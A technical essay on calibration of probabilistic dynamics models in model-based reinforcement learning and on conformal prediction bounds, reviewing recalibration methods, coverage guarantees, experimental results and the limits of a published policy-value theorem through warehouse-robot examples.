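# Calibrated dynamics models in model-based reinforcement learning and conformal bounds for policy evaluation

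## Dynamics models, calibration and conformal prediction

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns from experience how its environment responds to its actions and uses that knowledge to choose what to do next. The learned predictor is called a dynamics model, or world model. Many dynamics models output a probability distribution over next states instead of a single prediction. A planner can use the distribution to avoid actions that carry a small chance of a bad outcome, but this helps only if the probabilities are roughly right.

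Suppose a wheeled robot in a warehouse has a model that predicts, before each move, a region of floor where the robot will end up with 90% probability. Engineers log a few thousand moves and find that the robot ends up inside the region only 70% of the time, so it misses the region three times as often as a planner using the model would expect. The engineers could adjust the model's probabilities to match the observed frequencies, or keep the model and enlarge the region by an amount computed from its past errors. Both corrections depend on the logged moves, so they may not hold under a different planner that sends the robot to other parts of the floor.

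### Agent, model and policy

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition distribution T(s′ | s, a) over the next state s′ given the current state s and action a, and a reward at each step. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend on the past only through the current state and action. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for picking actions from states. The return is the total reward collected in one run of a policy, and it varies between runs because the environment is random. The value of a policy is its expected return from a given start state, which is a fixed number. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) uses runs of fixed length H, so the value is V(x) = E[r₁ + … + r_H | s₁ = x]. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*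 (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) lets runs continue forever and multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, with γ below 1, to keep the sum finite.

The agent does not know T, so it collects transitions (s, a, s′) and fits a dynamics model to them. To plan by simulated rollouts, it takes a candidate sequence of actions and samples a next state from the model. It then feeds that state back in with the next action and repeats this up to some horizon, adding up the predicted rewards. It does this many times for each candidate and acts on the one with the highest average total reward. Every simulated step after the first starts from a state the model produced, so an error in the first step carries into the later ones.

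Off-policy evaluation estimates how a target policy would perform, using data gathered under a different behaviour policy. People use it when trying the new policy would be dangerous or unethical, as in medicine. Some techniques, which Foffano and colleagues classify as direct methods, learn a model of the system from the logged data and evaluate the target policy against it, so a mismatch between the model and the real system can bias the estimate. Most methods estimate the policy's value, which is its mean return. Some predict the return itself, which is random, and an interval meant to contain it differs from one meant to contain the mean.

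A predicted distribution can be wide for two reasons. The floor may be uneven, so that the same command from the same spot moves the robot 48 cm on one try and 53 cm on the next, and no amount of data will shrink that spread. Or the robot may hardly ever have driven in that aisle, in which case more data would help. Statisticians call the noise aleatoric uncertainty and the ignorance epistemic uncertainty. If θ stands for the unknown parameters of the dynamics, the variance of a predicted coordinate splits into

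Var(s′) = E[Var(s′ | θ)] + Var(E[s′ | θ]),

where the first term is the noise averaged over the plausible models and the second is the disagreement between them. A calibration check compares only the final distribution with what happened, so it cannot separate the two. That is harmless for someone who wants to know how often the robot will leave its region. It matters for an agent deciding where to explore, and it matters for how far a check carries over: ignorance is smallest where the behaviour policy went often, and those are the places where held-out data from the same policy will test the model.

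### Calibration, sharpness and scoring rules

Malik and colleagues define calibration in two forms. For a discrete state space, a model T̂ is calibrated if

P(S′ = s′ | T̂(S′ = s′ | S, A) = p) = p

for every state s′ and every p. Among all the transitions to which the model assigned a probability of 0.8, about 80% occur. For a continuous state, let F be the cumulative distribution function that the model outputs for a given state and action, so that F⁻¹(p) is the predicted p-quantile. Calibration then means P(S′ ≤ F⁻¹(p)) = p for every p: the outcome lands below the predicted 5% quantile 5% of the time, and so on up the scale. In both forms the probability P runs over states and actions as well as outcomes. Malik and colleagues treat S, A and S′ as independent draws from one joint distribution, and in practice that distribution belongs to whichever policy filled the log.

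The continuous form of calibration handles one number at a time, but a robot's state has several. If each of ten independent coordinates falls within its interval 90% of the time, all ten do so at once only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The same calculation applies to ten steps of a rollout with independent errors.

The standard diagnostic is the reliability curve. It is based on F(s′), the model's cumulative probability at the state that actually occurred, computed for each held-out transition. For thresholds p₁, …, p_m, the curve plots the fraction of transitions with F(s′) ≤ p_j against p_j. A calibrated model gives the diagonal because its values of F(s′), known as probability integral transforms, are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. Along one axis in the warehouse robot example, the 90% region runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. If the misses split evenly between the two sides,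 15% of outcomes fall below the first quantile and 85% below the second. The curve then lies above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, which indicates an overconfident model. Malik and colleagues summarize the curve by the sum of its squared gaps from the diagonal, here 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 over the two thresholds, and recommend computing it on data not used for training or recalibration.

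Proving that a model is calibrated is harder than plotting its calibration curve. For a yes-or-no event Y and a forecast f(X), the expected calibration error is E|P(Y = 1 | f(X)) − f(X)|. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that if the forecasts vary continuously, no upper bound on this error can both hold for every data distribution and shrink to zero as data accumulates. If the forecasts are sorted into fixed bins, such a bound exists. With probability 1 − δ, the true binned error exceeds the measured one by at most √(2 log(1/δ)/n), which is about 0.08 for 1,000 transitions and δ = 0.05. But the binned error can be far smaller than the unbinned error. In their example, an event is certain when X lies in the middle half of its range and impossible elsewhere, and the forecast stays close to one half but rises very slightly with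 X. With two bins the error is close to zero, while the unbinned error is one half because each forecast value corresponds to a single X, which determines the outcome.

A perfectly calibrated forecast may still not be useful. Suppose the robot's wheels slip on 2% of slow turns and 18% of fast ones, and the log contains equal numbers of each. A model that outputs 10% for every turn is calibrated on this log, but it does not help a planner choose between them. If the planner then takes only fast turns, the wheels slip 18% of the time and the 10% forecast is no longer calibrated.

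The constant forecast lacks sharpness, which is how concentrated a forecast is. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that sharpness depends only on the forecast, while calibration also depends on the outcome. Forecasters usually aim for the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated.

Proper scoring rules measure both qualities in one number. A scoring rule is a penalty computed from a forecast and an outcome. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) defines it as proper if the expected penalty is lowest when the forecast equals the true distribution. For a yes-or-no event with forecast probability p, the Brier score is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. When the true probability is c, the expected score is (p − c)² + c(1 − c), which is smallest at p = c. If c is instead the observed frequency among cases with the same forecast, the first term,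 averaged over all cases, measures miscalibration. The second, called the refinement term, is small when the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Three forecasts for the turning robot show how the terms trade off.

| Forecast for slow / fast turns | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 10% | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| 2% / 18% | 0 | 0.0836 | 0.0836 |
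| 0% / 30% | 0.0074 | 0.0836 | 0.0910 |

The middle forecast is better than the constant one because it uses the kind of turn. *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025) gives the general result that, among calibrated forecasts, extra information cannot lower the average sharpness. The last row is a difficulty for Malik and colleagues' argument that, for planning, it is much better to be calibrated than sharp. A planner using the overconfident forecast would correctly choose slow turns, while one using the calibrated 10% would have no basis for choosing. Their argument still holds because miscalibration can be repaired. Relabelling 0% as 2% and 30% as 18% turns the last row into the middle one, but no relabelling can make the constant forecast give different numbers for the two kinds of turn.

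*Proper Calibeating* shows that a small calibration term under the Brier score implies a small one under every bounded proper scoring rule, but that a model with a lower refinement term than another under one rule need not have a lower one under a different rule. So which of two calibrated models is sharper can depend on the scoring rule.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set that contains the outcome with a chosen probability 1 − α, which is a narrower aim than calibrating a whole distribution. Its users often call this calibration too, but correct coverage at one level does not make the values F(s′) uniform. The common version is split conformal prediction. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives a recipe that works for any predictor. For a dynamics model, where x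 is the current state and action and y is the next state, the recipe is as follows.

1. Fit a predictor f on training transitions and freeze it.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that is large when the prediction is bad. The simplest is the distance |y − f(x)|.
3. Compute the score on each of n held-out transitions, the calibration set.
4. Sort the scores and let q be the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
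5. For a new x, output every y whose score is at most q. With the distance score and a one-dimensional state this is the interval f(x) ± q.

With 19 calibration errors and α = 0.1, the prediction region's half-width is the 18th smallest error, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If that error is 6.2 cm, the region is the robot's predicted position plus or minus 6.2 cm.

This works because, if the 19 old moves and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, and no two errors are equal, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to 20. It is at most the 18th smallest old error exactly when its rank among all 20 is 18 or lower, which has probability 18/20, or 90%. In general, the coverage without ties is ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1), which lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n+1). Ties can only raise it. The coverage doesn't depend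 on the quality of f, so a bad model gets the same coverage as a good one, but its region is wide.

Freezing the predictor matters because a model overfits its training data, so its errors there are smaller than its errors on new moves. Counting n+1 cases instead of n matters most in small samples. With 20 errors, a naive 90% cut-off would be the 18th smallest, and the new error would fall below it with probability 18/21, or 86%. The corrected cut-off is the 19th smallest, which raises coverage to 19/21, or 90.5%. With eight errors or fewer, the required rank exceeds the number of errors, so the threshold is infinite and the region is the whole floor.

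The choice of score determines how useful the region is. Many dynamics models output a mean and a standard deviation σ(x). Using the error divided by σ(x) as the score gives regions of the form f(x) ± qσ(x), which are wider where the model is less certain. For a normal distribution, a 90% region extends 1.64 standard deviations either side of the mean. If the warehouse robot's errors are normal and a region built this way from the model's standard deviations contains only 70% of them, those standard deviations are too small by a factor of about 1.6, and with enough calibration data q will be about 2.6. The score can be any single number, so using the largest error over several coordinates gives a joint region and avoids the 35% problem.

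The conformal guarantee depends on exchangeability, which robot data can easily violate. Consecutive steps of one run are not exchangeable in general, since each begins where the last one ended. Calibrating on data from one policy and then deploying another also violates the assumption, and Foffano and colleagues name that shift as the main challenge in off-policy evaluation. Proposed remedies include weighting the scores by likelihood ratios, as in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), and adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold after each prediction according to whether the prediction set contained the outcome. Violations caused by model selection are easier to miss. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that if an engineer scores two models on the calibration set and keeps the one with the lower error, the guarantee no longer holds for that model, because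 the calibration errors helped to choose it.

### What the 90% averages over

The counting argument treats both the calibration set and the new move as random. As *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) stresses, the resulting probability is not conditional on either the calibration data or the test case. An engineer who computes one threshold from one calibration set and uses it for thousands of moves will get a fixed long-run coverage that may differ from 90%.

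For independent draws from one distribution, the spread of that coverage is known exactly. Let G be the distribution function of the model's errors. A threshold q has coverage G(q), and applying G to independent, continuously distributed errors turns them into uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The coverage is therefore distributed like the k-th smallest of n uniform numbers, which is Beta(k, n+1−k). With 19 errors and k = 18, this is Beta(18, 2), with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) observes that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration set gives unusually low coverage. Under Beta(18, 2), about 42% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, one in twelve gives less than 80%, and one in a hundred gives less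 than 70%, which would leave the robot no better off than before the correction. With n = 1,000, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest roughly that many calibration points for most purposes and put the typical coverage between 88% and 92%.

The Beta law needs stronger assumptions than the counting argument. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove it for independent, identically distributed data and warn that exchangeability alone does not guarantee coverage given the calibration set. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) does obtain a Beta law under exchangeability, but for a different quantity, the fraction of future cases covered as a batch of cases exchangeable with the calibration data grows without limit. For a finite batch, the same paper shows that the number of covered cases follows a Beta-Binomial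 distribution, which includes random variation from both the test batch and the calibration set. With 1,000 calibration errors but only 100 test moves, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 points, nearly all of it from the test, so a reported 87% on 100 moves is weak evidence that anything went wrong.

A designer can ask for a stronger guarantee, such as 95% confidence that this particular threshold covers at least 90% of future moves. Angelopoulos and colleagues obtain it for independent data by running the same procedure at a stricter level, calculated from the Beta distribution. Nineteen errors are too few for this guarantee, because even the largest has a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) of covering less than 90% of future moves. At least 29 errors are needed for the largest to be a sufficient threshold.

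The 90% is also an average over places. Suppose 90% of the logged moves were on smooth floor and 10% on a loading ramp, with one threshold for both. Coverage of 94.4% on the smooth floor and 50% on the ramp gives 0.9 × 94.4% + 0.1 × 50% = 90% overall, so the marginal guarantee holds even though the region misses half the outcomes on the ramp. More data of the same kind will not change this, since the threshold settles where surplus coverage on the floor offsets the shortfall on the ramp. If a new planner uses the ramp as a shortcut and makes half its moves there, its coverage drops to about 72%, although neither the model nor the physics of the warehouse has changed.

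Calibrating each region separately fixes this example. If the ramp's threshold comes only from ramp errors and the smooth floor's only from floor errors, coverage is at least 90% in each region. That coverage holds when a planner changes how much time it spends in each region, as long as the mix of moves within each region stays the same. Separate calibration needs more data, though. Nineteen logged moves would include about two on the ramp, and at the 90% level any region with fewer than nine errors gets an infinite threshold.

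Dividing the state space into finer regions cannot give a guarantee at every individual state. When X varies continuously, finite prediction regions cannot guarantee coverage conditional on the exact state and action, P(Y ∈ C(X) | X) ≥ 1 − α, without assumptions about the distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. For any state-action pair x and any next state y, however implausible, one can alter the true distribution so that the exact pair (x, y) occurs with some tiny probability. A sample of n transitions will almost never reveal the change. But a method that works for every distribution must also work for the altered one, under which x is always followed by y, so its prediction region at x must include y with probability at least 1 − α. Since y was arbitrary, the prediction region at x must be infinitely long with at least that probability, and this holds for every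 continuous distribution of X. A robot's position and speed are continuous, so someone has to choose regions of the state space large enough to collect errors in, and within each of them the 90% coverage is still an average over the states that the behaviour policy happened to visit.

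## Recalibrating a probabilistic dynamics model

Engineers can recalibrate a model by measuring how often outcomes fall below each of its predicted quantiles, then relabeling the quantiles with those frequencies. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018) developed this method in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* for any model that outputs a distribution over a number. A year later, Malik and colleagues added it to the training loop of a reinforcement learning agent. Recalibration takes little computation, but its benefit to a planner is less certain.

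### Relabelling the quantiles

Let F again be the model's cumulative distribution function for one state variable. Kuleshov and colleagues leave the model alone and train a second function R, from [0, 1] to [0, 1], so that R(F(·)) can replace F(·). The ideal choice is

R(p) = P(S′ ≤ F⁻¹(p)),

the true frequency with which outcomes fall below the model's p-quantile. If only 80 of 100 observed outcomes lie below the predicted 95% quantile, that quantile gets the new label 80%. R is therefore the reliability curve itself. To estimate it, Kuleshov and colleagues compute F(s′) for each transition in a calibration set and fit an increasing function to the resulting curve. They recommend isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting non-decreasing function without assuming a shape.

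For the warehouse robot whose 90% region contained only 70% of moves, R maps 0.05 to 0.15 and 0.95 to 0.85. A true 90% region runs between the original levels that R maps to 0.05 and 0.95. If the errors are normal, those levels are roughly 0.005 and 0.995, and the region extends 2.6 of the model's standard deviations on either side of the mean, the same factor that split conformal prediction gives. To simulate a move with the corrected model, a planner draws a uniform random number v between 0 and 1 and uses F⁻¹(R⁻¹(v)) as the next state.

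Unlike split conformal prediction, recalibration corrects all levels at once, but Kuleshov and colleagues guarantee calibration only with enough independent, identically distributed data. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the calibration curve measured from n independent transitions stays within √(ln 40 / (2n)) of the true curve at all levels simultaneously, with 95% probability. For n = 1,000, that is about 4 percentage points. The impossibility result for the expected calibration error does not apply here, because quantile calibration is measured over all forecasts together rather than separately for cases that share the same forecast.

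Kuleshov and colleagues advise fitting R on separate data or on the held-out folds from cross-validation, though in their experiments they fitted it on the training set and noticed no significant overfitting. They tested recalibration on eight standard regression datasets. It lowered the test calibration error of a Bayesian neural network on all eight and that of Bayesian linear regression on six. They also note that if the original model was overconfident, the recalibrated forecasts are less sharp.

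R takes only a probability as input, so it applies the same correction in every state, as a single conformal threshold does. Suppose half of the robot's logged moves are on smooth floor, where the model's standard deviation is correct, and half are on a ramp, where it is a third of the correct value. If the errors are normal, R extends the 90% region to 3.8 model standard deviations on either side of the mean on both surfaces. On the floor 1.6 would be enough, so the region is more than twice as wide as necessary and contains almost every outcome. On the ramp it contains 80% of outcomes, which brings the average to 90%. Malik and colleagues note a related limitation of their method, that recalibration can leave intervals calibrated but diffuse when the forecasts do not all come from the same family of distributions.

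Their other technical limit is that they recalibrate each state variable separately, which their models allow because the forecasts treat the variables as independent. They call exact recalibration computationally intractable for forecasts that do not factor this way. But state variables often move together. If the robot's wheels lose grip, it may overshoot forwards and slide sideways on the same move. Both coordinates can have perfectly calibrated 90% quantiles while the true chance of exceeding both at once is close to 10%. A model that treats the coordinates as independent would put that chance at 1%. This joint probability matters when a planner has to steer the robot past the corner of a shelf.

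### The loop around the model

Malik and colleagues add one step to the usual cycle of model-based reinforcement learning. Each round goes as follows.

1. Run the agent, planning with the current model, and add the new transitions to all the earlier ones.
2. Split the pooled transitions into a training set and a calibration set.
3. Train the dynamics model T̂ on the training set.
4. Fit the recalibrator R on the calibration set.
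5. Plan the next round with R ∘ T̂ in place of T̂.

The method requires no change to the model or the planner, so it can be added to almost any existing agent. But the calibration set in step 4 mixes transitions from everything the agent has done so far. After ten rounds of equal length, a tenth of the transitions come from the newest plan, and none come from the plan that will use the corrected model. If that next plan takes the robot up the ramp for the first time, the model's errors there enter the calibration set one round late and are diluted by data from the earlier rounds. The loop corrects itself once the agent's behaviour settles down. In the early rounds, when behaviour changes fastest, the data are poorly described as independent draws from one fixed distribution.

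Consecutive steps of a run resemble each other, so randomly splitting the data by individual transitions puts near-copies of the training data into the calibration set and makes the model look better than it is. Splitting it by whole runs avoids this.

### Bandits, groceries and simulated robots

Kuleshov and colleagues ran the first test of recalibration in reinforcement learning, before the loop was introduced. They simulated a shop that orders one perishable grocery item, using a recurrent neural network's forecasts of daily sales as the transition model. Items cost $1.29, sold for $1.99 and spoiled after five days. Averaged over four stores, the agent with recalibrated forecasts earned $61,690, against $60,894 with a deep ensemble and $60,082 with concrete dropout, two other ways of getting uncertainty from a neural network. It therefore earned 1% to 3% more than the alternatives. The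 comparison does not include the same network without recalibration, so it does not isolate the effect of recalibration.

Malik and colleagues made that comparison in three settings. One was the contextual bandit, where the agent sees a description of the situation, picks one of several options and receives a reward. The choice doesn't affect the next situation, so there are no dynamics to learn, only the uncertainty of each option's reward. The LinUCB algorithm predicts each reward with a linear model and picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound, μ + ασ, which favours options that have high predicted rewards or have rarely been tried. The table gives total reward over 2,000 examples, averaged over ten trials.

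| Dataset | LinUCB | LinUCB with recalibration | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (synthetic) | 1,209.8 ± 12.1 | 1,210.3 ± 12.1 | 1,231.8 |
| Beta (synthetic) | 1,176.3 ± 11.9 | 1,174.6 ± 12.0 | 1,202.3 |
| Mushroom | 1,429.4 ± 154.0 | 1,676.1 ± 164.1 | 3,122.0 |
| Covertype | 558.1 ± 3.5 | 677.8 ± 5.0 | 1,200.0 |
| Adult | 131.3 ± 1.2 | 198.9 ± 4.7 | 1,200.0 |
| Census | 207.6 ± 1.7 | 603.7 ± 3.8 | 1,200.0 |

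Recalibration made no difference on the two synthetic datasets, where the linear assumption holds. It helped on the four real datasets, though the mushroom result is within the noise. On the census dataset, it raised performance from 17% to 50% of the optimum. In rounds where only the recalibrated version chose correctly, Malik and colleagues found that plain LinUCB had underestimated the best option and overestimated the one it picked.

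Part of the gain may have a simpler explanation. LinUCB's forecasts are normal, so if the same R is used for all the options, a recalibrated upper quantile is still the mean plus the same multiple of σ for every option. Recalibration then amounts to choosing α from data. That is useful, but a hand-tuned α might do as well, and the table has only one uncalibrated column to compare against.

The second test returned to groceries on a larger scale, with the 100 best-selling items of an Ecuadorian supermarket chain. A neural network trained on sales from January 2014 to May 2016 forecast demand up to five days ahead. The planner simulated 5,000 random order sequences, estimated each one's reward from 300 samples, and placed the first order of the best sequence. The reward was minus the sum of units wasted and units of unmet demand. Malik and colleagues ran the planner on the three months after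 the training period.

| | Recalibrated | Uncalibrated | Rule of thumb (1.5 × expected demand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units shipped | 332,150 | 319,692 | 338,011 |
| Wasted | 7,466 | 3,148 | 13,699 |
| Unmet demand | 9,327 | 17,358 | 11,817 |
| Reward | −16,793 | −20,506 | −25,516 |

Malik and colleagues report a 14% improvement over the uncalibrated planner, but the totals in their table give 18%. The recalibrated planner wasted more than twice as much food but nearly halved the shortages. Since the reward weighs the two equally, the uncalibrated planner was ordering too little.

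This is the clearest of their planning results, but the task also suits the method unusually well, because orders change the stock on the shelf but not what customers want. A forecast calibrated on past demand therefore stays relevant under any ordering policy, and the only shift to worry about is from one season to the next. A robot's model lacks this advantage because the robot's actions determine which states the model will have to predict.

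For robots, Malik and colleagues started from PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), which Chua, Calandra and colleagues introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018). PETS trains five neural networks, each on its own random resample of the logged transitions. Each network outputs a normal distribution over the next state. The variance of that distribution represents noise in the environment, while disagreement between the networks represents uncertainty from limited data. To evaluate a sequence of actions, the planner runs many simulated states, called particles, through the networks. It carries out only the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, PETS matched the final performance of Soft Actor-Critic, a leading method that uses no dynamics model,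 using an eighth as much data.

Malik and colleagues started with a variant of PETS that redraws the particles at every step from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. They added a sigmoid recalibration layer for each state variable and refitted it after every trial on separate data. In three tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, the recalibrated agent did at least as well as the original. On HalfCheetah it came close to the best known reward after about 180,000 time steps, which they describe as 50% fewer samples than the previous leading approach. Their curves plot the highest reward reached so far, averaged over ten trials. Such curves can never fall, so they show how soon an agent first does well but not how reliably it continues to. On Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the original forecasts were too wide in early trials and recalibration narrowed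 them. In later trials the original and recalibrated forecasts were almost identical.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of these experiments, but two later comparisons raise doubts about how much calibration matters to this kind of planner. In *Model-based micro-data reinforcement learning*, Kégl, Hurtado and Thomas (2021) tested different learned models of Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, with the same simple planner, which tries 100 random action sequences ten steps ahead. They measured each model's calibration at one step and at ten. When the task required forecasts with several separate peaks, models that could represent them performed much better. Otherwise, models that predicted a single next state, with no uncertainty, did as well as probabilistic ones or slightly better, though the difference was not significant. Kégl and colleagues acknowledge that this may be specific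 to Acrobot, which also has no noise.

Shahid and Fleming (2025), in *HopCast*, replaced the ensemble in PETS with a model that had produced better-calibrated multi-step forecasts in separate tests, but the rewards hardly changed.

| Task | HopCast | PETS (published results) |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 181 ± 2.3 | 183 |
| Pusher | −45 ± 4.3 | −46 |
| Reacher | −44 ± 3.4 | −43 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,170 ± 40 | 7,100 |

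Shahid and Fleming took the PETS results from Chua and colleagues instead of rerunning the experiments, and their own model also changes the point predictions. Small differences between the two methods are therefore weak evidence for or against calibration, but a large benefit from calibration should still have been visible.

The benefit of calibration plausibly depends on the reward function. For a planner that maximizes average reward, the spread of a forecast matters only where the reward is nonlinear. If reward is proportional to forward speed, the average reward depends only on the mean speed, so changing the predicted spread has no effect. In the shop, the penalty changes direction where stock equals demand, so the best order size depends on the spread. Calibration should matter most for nonlinear rewards like this one, including those in any task with a cliff edge or a collision penalty.

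### The policy-value theorem and its condition

Malik and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for calibration. If an action has an 80% chance of leading to a state with reward 1 and otherwise leads to a state with reward −1, its expected reward is 0.6. A model that predicts a 60% chance instead would estimate the expected reward as 0.2, and errors like this can make a planner choose the wrong action. More generally, they prove that in a discrete Markov decision process, a policy has the same value under the true dynamics T as under any calibrated dynamics T̂.

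The proof rests on a short lemma. If T̂ is calibrated, then for each next state j the average predicted probability equals the true frequency, P(S′ = j) = E[T̂(j | S, A)]. Multiplying by any function G(j) and summing over j gives

E[G(S′)] = E[Σⱼ T̂(j | S, A) G(j)],

so the model gets every average over next states right, provided that the average also runs over the states and actions on which it is calibrated.

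The theorem's main condition sits in that proviso, and Malik and colleagues spell it out only in the appendix. Calibration there refers to the joint distribution

P(s, a, s′) = σ_π(s) π(a | s) T(s′ | s, a),

where π is the policy under evaluation and σ_π is its stationary distribution, the share of time it spends in each state in the long run. The model has to be calibrated on data from the very policy whose value it is to predict. The value in question is also an average over start states drawn from σ_π, and the theorem promises nothing for a particular start.

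The published proof has a gap, because it inserts the true value function V at the next state where someone planning inside the model would have the model's own value function V̂. The gap can be closed, and closing it is instructive. Write v̂ for the average of V̂ over σ_π. Applying the lemma with G = V̂ replaces the model's next states by real ones. Real next states again have distribution σ_π, since that is what stationary means. Hence

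v̂ = E_σ[R(S)] + γ v̂, and so v̂ = E_σ[R(S)] / (1 − γ).

The same steps with T give the same answer, so the theorem is true, but the answer no longer contains T̂. The theorem covers only the policy whose stationary distribution the data come from, and we can estimate that policy's value without a dynamics model by averaging the logged rewards and dividing by 1 − γ.

A model calibrated on data from one policy can fail completely for any other policy. Suppose action A leads to the good state with probability 0.9 and action B with probability 0.1, whatever the current state. The agent earns 1 each time it arrives in the good state, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The data come from a policy that chooses A and B with equal probability, so half of all transitions end in the good state. A model that always predicts the good state with probability 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on these data.

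| Policy | True value | Value under the 0.5 model |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 5 | 5 |
| Always A | 9 | 5 |
| Always B | 1 | 5 |

The coin-flipping policy gets its correct value, as the theorem implies, but the planner needs to compare A with B, and the model gives them the same value. As with the constant forecast for slow and fast turns, relabelling cannot separate them. If the agent breaks the tie in favour of A and runs another round, 90% of the new transitions end in the good state. A recalibrator fitted to those transitions relabels 0.5 as 0.9 for both actions, so the estimated value of always choosing A is correct, but the estimate for always choosing B is 9 instead of 1. Only retraining the model itself, with the action as an input and enough examples of each action, can separate them, and passing a calibration test does not show that it has done so.

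Malik and colleagues concede that a miscalibrated model may still plan well if it ranks the actions correctly. The two-action model, by contrast, gives correct probabilities on its data but does not rank the actions.

Theorists of exploration use the word "calibrated" for a much stronger property, which adds to the confusion. In *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026), a model with mean prediction μ and uncertainty σ is calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

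|f(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ β σ(s, a)

for all states, all actions and all rounds at once, where f is the true dynamics function and β a scaling factor. (The paper's setting has a second action, chosen by an adversary, which the formula here omits.) An agent can safely explore on the basis of such a bound, because the bound holds wherever the agent decides to go. It is provable for functions with a known degree of smoothness. For neural networks, the paper points to recalibration of one-step predictions, and *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (2020) likewise cites Kuleshov and colleagues for the claim that recalibration can make networks satisfy its calibration assumption.

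Their method does not deliver that, because it makes frequencies right on average over logged transitions, while the bound must hold at the worst state and action, including ones the agent has never tried. The model that always predicts 0.5 would have the right average frequencies but violate the bound for any σ that is small compared with the difference between A and B. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) is more careful. It describes how to obtain a provably well-calibrated dynamics model, especially when the data distribution shifts, as a challenging open question, and uses an ensemble as a heuristic substitute.

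### One step and many steps

The recalibrator in Malik and colleagues' loop adjusts the model's predictions one step at a time, but a planner uses predictions several steps ahead. Calibrated one-step predictions do not guarantee calibrated predictions over a whole rollout.

Suppose each robot in a fleet has a constant sideways drift caused by slightly uneven wheels. Across the fleet, the drift per step is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The model's inputs don't identify the robot, so it learns this distribution from the pooled logs. Its one-step predictions are therefore calibrated, and its reliability curve is the diagonal. In a rollout, the model draws fresh noise at each step, and independent errors partly cancel, so its predicted standard deviation after 25 steps is √25 × σ = 5σ. A real robot drifts by the same amount at every step, so the true standard deviation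 is 25σ. If σ is 1 cm, the model's 90% interval after 25 steps extends about 8 cm either side of zero and contains only 26% of the robots. The ratio of the true standard deviation to the predicted one grows with the square root of the number of steps.

The same thing can happen with a discrete state that the model observes fully. For example, a machine that is either working or jammed might stay in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. It spends half its time in each state, so a model that always predicts 0.5 is calibrated on the long-run data. By the theorem, the model also gets the average value right. The probability that ten consecutive observations all find the machine jammed is 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or 19%, but the model predicts 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%. Its simulated runs therefore contain almost no long jams, and its distribution of returns is badly wrong despite the correct mean.

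Chua and colleagues had seen part of this problem when they designed PETS. In the version called TS1, each particle switches to a randomly chosen network at every step. In TS∞, each particle keeps one network for the whole rollout, because the true dynamics do not change over time. If each network represented a different estimate of one robot's drift, TS1 would average out the estimates and reproduce the 5σ error, while TS∞ would give the correct 25σ. TS∞ helps only when the networks' estimates of the drift differ. Networks trained on the pooled logs of a large fleet would all learn the same mean of zero and the same noise, and neither version would recover the missing spread.

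Another difficulty is that the recalibrator learns from forecasts that start at real states, but some simulated states in a rollout would never occur in the real system. No logged outcomes exist to check forecasts that start from those states.

Shahid and Fleming measured how much the choice of propagation method affects calibration. They trained ensembles on five simulated physical and biological systems at three noise levels, with no agent or actions, and compared long forecasts with the truth. Their calibration error sums the squared gaps between nominal and observed coverage for nine intervals, from 10% to 90%. Trajectory sampling averaged 0.075, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 9 percentage points. Passing only the mean forward averaged 0.21, or about 15 points. Refitting a single normal distribution to the whole cloud at each step averaged 0.68, or about 27 points. But on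 the Lotka–Volterra predator-prey model with little noise, passing the mean forward was far better calibrated than trajectory sampling.

HopCast, the proposed alternative, calibrates long forecasts directly. It runs a deterministic model forward over known trajectories and stores the errors at every step. For a new forecast, it builds the interval from the stored errors of cases with a similar starting point, current state and elapsed time. Its calibration error averaged 0.046, or about 7 points. The interval can shrink again later in a rollout if past errors were small there, whereas propagated uncertainty tends to accumulate. However, the stored errors cover only horizons up to the length of the training trajectories.

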